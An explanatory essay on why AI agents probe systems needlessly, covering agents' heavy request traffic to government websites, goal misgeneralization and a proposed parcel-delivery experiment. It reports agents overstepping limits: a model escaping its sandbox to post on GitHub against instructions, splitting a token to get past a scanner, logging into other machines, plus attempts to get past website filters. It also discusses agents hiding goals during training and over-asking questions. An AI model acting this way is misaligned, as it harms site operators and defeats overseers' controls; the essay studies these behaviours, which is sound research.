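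On June 17, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website that holds civil rights data about schools. The requests match a question in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark for web research, about which of four states had the highest ratio of school counselors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–2018. The question has nothing to do with hacking, and the data are public. The match suggests the agents were working on a graded exercise.

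Some of the probing had an obvious use. The website's database uses numbers to identify years, topics and states, and agents often tried numbers in order until they found the one for 2017–2018, which they needed to look up the answer. But the agents also made one rudimentary, unsuccessful attempt to get past the site's filters, after about 40 seconds of requests with unusual values. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of the unusual requests is unclear because they could see the requests but not the agents' reasoning.

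We can't tell whether 200,000 requests were excessive for a question that needs only eight figures, two for each state, because we don't know how many agents were involved. If 10,000 agents tried the question, each made about 20 requests, which could be reasonable for a site with unfamiliar codes. If 100 agents tried it, each made about 2,000. Many agents must have rediscovered the same codes, so a request that was useful to one agent could have been redundant for the group.

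### Which agents were OpenAI's

OpenAI has confirmed some of the activity on government websites, but the evidence for the rest varies. According to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026), the company said on September 25 that its models had accessed public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC systems.

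| Website | What agents did | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| SEC and Census Bureau | Accessed public information | OpenAI confirmed it |
| Department of Education | More than 200,000 requests, including one failed attempt to get past the filters | More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai" |
| Library and Archives Canada | 899 requests, 13 of them apparently failed attacks | Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute it to OpenAI |

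The tags on the Education requests suggest a link to the DeepSearchQA question. Of the tagged requests, 99.6% used the combination of codes that fits that question. But tagged requests make up only about 5% of the total, and a tag is weaker evidence than a company's own records.

The Canadian requests, on May 28 and June 9, were for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. They resemble earlier activity that the researchers had attributed to OpenAI's agents, both in their focus on obscure facts and in their aggressive methods. Other companies' agents could plausibly behave the same way on similar tasks.

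Cable and colleagues also found aggressive requests, short of hacking, to websites of the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and agencies in five states. Some of the requests violated the sites' usage policies. The researchers have found no case in these records of agents obtaining non-public information. The Department of Education said it had seen no effect on its services.

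Similar searches affected smaller sites. Fortune (2026) describes more than 100 messages in which agents coordinated on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa. It also reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt University news page tens of thousands of times. Their queries for FBI crime data ended up in a log that anyone could read, along with the access key of a user who had no part in the search.

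### Unwanted but not needless

In the government cases, the agents doing the unwanted probing apparently still lacked their answer. Given how they were scored, another request could be worthwhile as long as it might produce a missing figure, because the agent lost nothing by making it. The website's operators dealt with the traffic, and nothing suggests that the traffic affected the agents' score. Gopher's question about the value of 6, by contrast, could not have helped with the sum.

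The pattern is consistent with what OpenAI found in training, where agents probed their surroundings most when the usual tools did not work. We would also expect it from a capable agent whose score rewards finding the fact regardless of how. But without the agents' reasoning, we cannot confirm that they tried the aggressive routes only after the ordinary ones had failed.

The request records could still contain needless probes. If an agent kept querying the site after retrieving all eight figures for the counselor question, most of its later requests would be needless, apart from a check or two on figures it had reason to doubt. To find such a case, researchers would need to group the requests by agent and put them in order. OpenAI could do this more easily from its own logs, which would also contain anything the agent wrote about why it continued.

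## Whether the habit would carry over to settings where probing is costly or forbidden

Most of the agents in the 2026 incidents still lacked something, so their behaviour says little about an agent that has everything it needs and could do damage by checking further. The argument that some agents would check anyway has five premises:

1. The tasks an agent trains on usually hide something it needs.
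2. Probing on those tasks is cheap and harmless.
3. Several policies fit that experience equally well.
4. Training sometimes produces one that keeps probing when the task is known.
5. After deployment, some probes are costly or forbidden.

If all five hold, some deployed agents will make harmful probes that they don't need. But there is a gap before this conclusion, because an agent could keep probing known tasks when probes have little downside and still stop when the downside is serious. The conclusion requires an agent that overlooks both what it already knows and the downside of probing, and evidence that an agent overlooks one doesn't show that it overlooks the other.

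### How well the premises hold

The claim that training tasks leave out information the agent needs fits small meta-trained agents best. Language models have also trained on huge numbers of requests that contain everything needed to answer them, such as a paragraph to translate. For these models, the claim applies mainly to the later stage of reinforcement learning with tools, where an agent often has to find a file or a fact before it can do the task.

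Harm to others affects what an agent learns about probing only if it also lowers the agent's reward. In the 2026 incidents, agents in training sent unwanted traffic to other people's websites, but nothing suggests that this lowered their scores. How much reward an agent loses by probing also depends on how its designers set up training. Ajeya Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagines a company training a model called Alex to do scientific research on a computer. Alex works with downloaded copies of parts of the internet, so its searches disturb nobody. But it also earns more reward for solving maths puzzles quickly, and Cotra notes that the company could measure speed by how much human help Alex uses. An agent trained that way would lose reward by asking questions.

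The best-supported premise is that the policies tie, since policies that training never separates must score the same. Shah and colleagues use "fixed" for features of the world that stay the same throughout training. They imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for its user's meetings and keeps booking them when she wants a video call. The need to find out a task's details could also be a fixed feature. Shah and colleagues called for research into what fraction of fixed features cause goal misgeneralization when they change.

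Whether training produces agents that keep probing is much less certain, and some evidence suggests it does not. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), a language-model agent had 50 rounds to delegate work to either of two other agents. Across 30 runs, the models usually settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, even when it was the worse one.

The tendency to ask too many questions also varies between models. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with some information removed. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38% of the trials where it asked anything. Google's Gemini models tended to ask for too little, and did so in 31% of such trials. The missing information gave the models reason to ask something, and the percentages exclude trials in which they asked nothing. Still, if training on incomplete tasks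 reliably led to excessive questions, the leading models would probably resemble each other more.

Some probes can do harm in deployment. A trial order can charge a customer's card, and a test command can interrupt a live service. Other probes, such as reading a public page, rarely hurt anyone.

### Curiosity as a learned goal

An agent can probe out of habit without valuing information. However, some researchers argue that agents may come to pursue generally useful things for their own sake, and they give curiosity as one example.

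*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a policy as planning towards a goal if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to outcomes it favours. In the paper's first version, Ngo gives curiosity and making money as examples of goals useful across many environments. Developers want an agent to pursue these goals only as steps towards something else. But these goals help with so many tasks that training may strengthen them everywhere, even without rewarding them directly.

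Ngo also doubts that such a goal would include a stopping point. In the Effective Altruism Forum version of *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, he considers an agent that wants more novel experiences, "but not too many, and not too novel", and sees little reason to expect those limits to hold as systems become more intelligent.

This prediction is about artificial general intelligence, or systems that match people across a wide range of mental work, and Ngo acknowledged that there was no direct evidence about them. He thought most policies in 2022 followed heuristics, going straight from a type of situation to an action without weighing the outcome. A heuristic of asking first could cause needless probes, but it wouldn't make an agent invent new ways to gather information.

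In a later version of the paper, Ngo and colleagues suggest that an agent might learn a goal that usually leads to reward, along with narrow exceptions for the few cases where it doesn't. This weakens the case that agents will keep probing, because an agent could learn to seek information except when the task is known, if training included enough known tasks to teach the exception.

Cotra makes a more limited claim. Early in training, Alex would earn more reward if it had a drive to understand parts of the world better, to be helpful, or to finish certain tasks quickly and efficiently. She argues that the training data would not determine which of these drives grew into a lasting goal, so developers cannot count on getting a helpful one. She doesn't predict that Alex would become curious. On her account, it could just as well end up with a drive for speed, which would make it probe less.

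Gopher's question about the value of 6 looks more like habit than curiosity, since a curious agent would look for something new.

### Pressure to save time and computation

Needless probes take time and computation, so developers have a commercial reason to train agents not to make them. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that asks the user questions on behalf of a coding agent before the agent starts work. Training rewarded questions that were relevant to the task and that the user could answer. On coding tasks with incomplete instructions, the agent succeeded 36.8% of the time with this model's questions. That was about the same as with GPT-5's questions, and 88% of the agent's success rate with full instructions. The small model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task, and GPT-5 asked 5.1.

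Training can clearly make a model ask questions more efficiently. But every one of these tasks was missing some information, so we can't tell from the comparison whether the model would ask no questions when it already had everything it needed.

Penalizing an agent for the computation it uses protects other people only if the probes that use the most computation are also the most harmful. Such a penalty would discourage reading thousands of pages of documentation, which harms nobody, far more than sending a one-line command to a live database, which takes almost no computation but could lock out the database's users.

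Ngo raises a more speculative problem. An agent that had curiosity as a long-term goal and understood its own training well might probe less during training so that developers would deploy it and leave its goal unchanged. Penalties would then change when it probed but not its goal. None of the needless probes described so far requires this explanation.

### Instructions about what to leave alone

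Developers can also tell an agent which systems it may not touch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how such instructions failed during limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models generally stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

In one test, the model was instructed to post results only to Slack, a messaging service, but under the benchmark's rules, entrants were supposed to post on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software barrier meant to keep it off the internet. It then posted on GitHub, which followed the benchmark's rules but broke the instruction to use only Slack.

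In a different test, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a code that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. It wrote openly that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training a model to remember them kept it within its limits for longer. Forgetting a ban is a capability failure, so a more capable model should do it less. The split-token case needs a different remedy, because the model had registered the restriction and was working against it.

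After pausing access, OpenAI added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the missed actions to be low in severity. In one case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared, then logged in to its user's other live machines "without a good reason to do so". It also tried and failed to log in to other employees' machines.

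OpenAI reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks after it restored limited access. This suggests that instructions can work fairly well when training and outside enforcement support them, though the evidence is one company's account of a short trial.

An agent forbidden to probe can also ask for permission. Shah and colleagues discuss a related safeguard, in which a system keeps track of several goals that fit its training and defers to people when those goals would lead to different actions. They warn that the system may be too cautious if it can act only when all the goals lead to the same action. With this safeguard, an agent that probes needlessly could ask needless questions instead. That would usually be an improvement, since a question wastes a person's time but rarely damages a live system.

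### Working out the value of each probe

A capable agent might have no fixed habit, because it could decide each time whether a probe was worthwhile. Some agents in the Hugging Face incident did roughly this when they decided against an experiment. The model that Ding and colleagues tested also began to weigh whether its tests were worthwhile once it knew the odds.

This reply is convincing if the agent probes needlessly because it reasons badly. However, an agent that correctly judges the benefit of a probe will probe less only if it also considers what it loses by probing. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure of its answer and loses nothing by making a perfect check. Checking raises its expected score by 0.001, so it should check. If the check is imperfect and leaves it 99.99% sure, another check may still be worth making. An agent that calculates perfectly but loses nothing by probing has no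 reason to stop while any available probe might change its answer. Ngo and colleagues describe a similar worry from the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who imagined an agent that has very probably achieved its goal but makes ever larger plans to increase that probability.

Greater ability could increase needless probing if the agent has learned the wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that uses one learned model to predict the results of its actions and another to score them. Improving the predictions should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the scores are biased, it can also help the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively. An agent that scored new information too highly would become better at finding information, whether or not its task required it.

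### How a small rate adds up

As a hypothetical example, suppose agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and make one needless probe in 1% of them. That makes 100,000 needless probes a day. If one in 10,000 does harm, there are ten harmful probes a day.

Counting needless probes is a far more practical way to detect this problem than testing for harm. At the same rates, a test of 1,000 tasks would produce about ten needless probes but only 0.001 harmful ones on average. A developer would need to run about three million tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing even one harmful probe.

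The same arithmetic suggests that needless probes might cause only a small part of the harm from probing. Suppose the agents also make two useful probes per task, and these are just as likely to do harm. Useful probes would then cause 2,000 harmful events a day, so eliminating every needless probe would prevent only about 0.5% of all harmful events. But useful probes bring some benefit in return, and needless probes could be riskier than average, for example if agents turn to unfamiliar systems after finishing with the usual ones.

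These averages assume that harmful probes happen independently. If a company changed its website so that a common request triggered a purchase, thousands of agents could make the same harmful probe on the same day.

### Harm to other people and harm that nobody can undo

A reward for completing the task doesn't account for a probe's effects on other people. Suppose a probe raises an agent's chance of success by two percentage points but has a 1% chance of causing another person a loss equal in value to ten successful tasks. On average, the agent gains 0.02 of a task's value and the other person loses 0.10. The net loss is 0.08, but an agent trained only to complete the task should still make the probe.

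Even a perfect stopping rule based only on the agent's own reward would allow a probe that increases that reward but causes someone else a loss. The probe is needless only if the calculation includes that loss. A designer could subtract the loss during training, but would first have to find out about it, and the people who run an affected website usually don't grade the agent's work.

Learning from experience is less effective at preventing irreversible harm. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns reward by chopping down trees in a small simulated world and keeps learning as it goes. Trees grow back faster when more are standing, so the best policy is to leave some. While the agent was bad at chopping, getting better at it always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long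 time. It eventually learned to chop sustainably because new trees still appeared occasionally. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent wiped out the trees permanently.

An agent that can learn about a probe's harm only by causing it would have the same problem with probing as with chopping. Publishing information can be just as hard to reverse. OpenAI quickly closed its model's post on GitHub, but other entrants had already read it, and six later record-setting submissions cited it. The post happened to contain a useful training method, but a password or a patient's records would have been just as hard to take back.

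Telling an agent to avoid irreversible actions helps only if it can recognize them. OpenAI's model once tried to clear some stuck processes with a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran.

### An experiment with parcels

A small simulation could test whether a habit of probing persists when the agent knows the task and probing is heavily penalized. In each task, the agent has to deliver a parcel to one of eight rooms, earning 1 for the right room and 0 for any other. It can call a directory that always gives the right room, and in ordinary training each call subtracts 0.01 from its reward.

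One group of agents never gets the room number in its training instructions, so it always needs the directory. Three other groups get a reliable room number in 1%, 10% or 50% of their training tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in this way.

Half of the agents in each group should train with a fixed penalty per call and half with a stated penalty that varies. The researchers could then tell whether an agent fails to use the room number or fails to weigh the penalty. All groups should also train with notes about something else, such as a blocked corridor, and be told how reliable those notes are. Otherwise, agents that never received a room number in training might ignore it only because they had not learned to read notes.

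After training, the researchers would vary four things:

- Whether the instructions contain the room number.
- Whether that number is right 70%, 95% or 100% of the time.
- Whether a call costs 0.01, 0.1 or 1.
- Whether the instructions permit calls.

Reliability matters only when there is a room number, so there are 24 combinations. The table shows the best choice when calls are allowed. With no number, a guess is right one time in eight, so a call adds 0.875 to the expected reward before subtracting the penalty for calling.

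| Room number in the instructions | Gain from a call | Call costs 0.01 | Call costs 0.1 | Call costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.875 | Call | Call | Guess |
| Right 70% of the time | 0.30 | Call | Call | Deliver |
| Right 95% of the time | 0.05 | Call | Deliver | Deliver |
| Always right | 0 | Deliver | Deliver | Deliver |

Two further tests would help explain any needless calls. In some tasks, the researchers could remove the directory and see whether the agent goes to the stated room. In others, they could add a noticeboard with new but irrelevant information. A curious agent should read the noticeboard, while one that calls the directory out of habit should ignore it. The researchers would also need to train many copies of each agent from different random starting weights, because only a few copies might learn the habit.

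### What each explanation predicts

The reward in this simulation doesn't favour needless calls. To test the effect of a flawed score, the researchers would need an extra group that earns a bonus of 0.15 for its first call in every training task. The table shows the behaviour predicted if one explanation accounts for all of an agent's needless calls.

| Explanation | Reliable number, no directory | Number becomes more reliable | Calls become more expensive | Known tasks added to training |
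|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal misgeneralization | Goes to the right room | Calls continue | Calls continue, unless training taught the agent to weigh the cost | Needless calls become rare |
| Capability failure | Often goes to a wrong room | Calls continue | Calls may fall, but more parcels go astray | Helps only if the agent learns to use the number |
| Flawed score | Goes to the right room | Calls continue | Calls continue until the cost exceeds the bonus, if the agent has learned to weigh it | Calls continue until the designer removes the bonus |
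| Remaining doubt | Goes to the right room | Calls become rare | Calls stop once they cost more than they are worth | Calls fall if the numbers in training were reliable |

Goal misgeneralization and a flawed score look alike after training, so telling them apart requires comparing agents trained with and without the bonus. A real agent might have more than one fault, such as some justified doubt combined with a habit of calling.

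A ban on calls is less informative about the cause, because doubt and habit could lead to the same behavior. An agent that doubts the number should accept the risk or ask for permission if it has learned to obey such bans, and an agent with a habit of calling might also obey. Blocking a call and watching what the agent does next would be more revealing. If the agent had a reliable room number and still looked for another way into the directory, doubt would be a difficult explanation to defend, especially if each attempt cost 1.

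### Which parts researchers have already run

*AM-Bench* (2026) gives agents the same task either with all the information they need or with some of it ambiguous or missing, and records whether they ask a user or controller for information or permission. If the complete versions really are complete, the requests agents make on them would be a direct count of needless questions. The count excludes agents' own checks of their tools' results, so it would miss any needless ones.

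The benchmark also separates how often an agent asks from how much the answers could help. If an agent asks in 40% of runs, and full information would have raised its score in those runs by 0.3, the potential gain averages 0.12 across all runs. If another agent asks twice as often, in 80% of runs, but full information would have added only 0.1 in those runs, its potential gain averages 0.08.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, changed the training. With prompting alone, models either asked for clarification on every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. Their method, CIGAsk, credits a question similarly to how *TRACE* credits a search, by how much the user's reply improves a fixed model's prediction of the correct answer. It adds a separate bonus or penalty that depends on whether the query is labeled ambiguous. This is close to adding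 known tasks to training, but the labels give the model direct feedback on when it should have asked. In the parcel simulation, an agent would have to learn this from a loss of 0.01.

The work by Ding and colleagues is the closest to the part of the experiment that varies the cost of probing. Their trained agent still ran a test first when tests were relatively expensive.

None of these studies compares agents trained with and without known tasks and then increases the penalty for probing. The parcel version would need only small networks, but its results might not hold for language models, which have already seen many requests with no missing information. To test that, researchers could give copies of one language model the same amount of further training, but include known tasks for only some of them.
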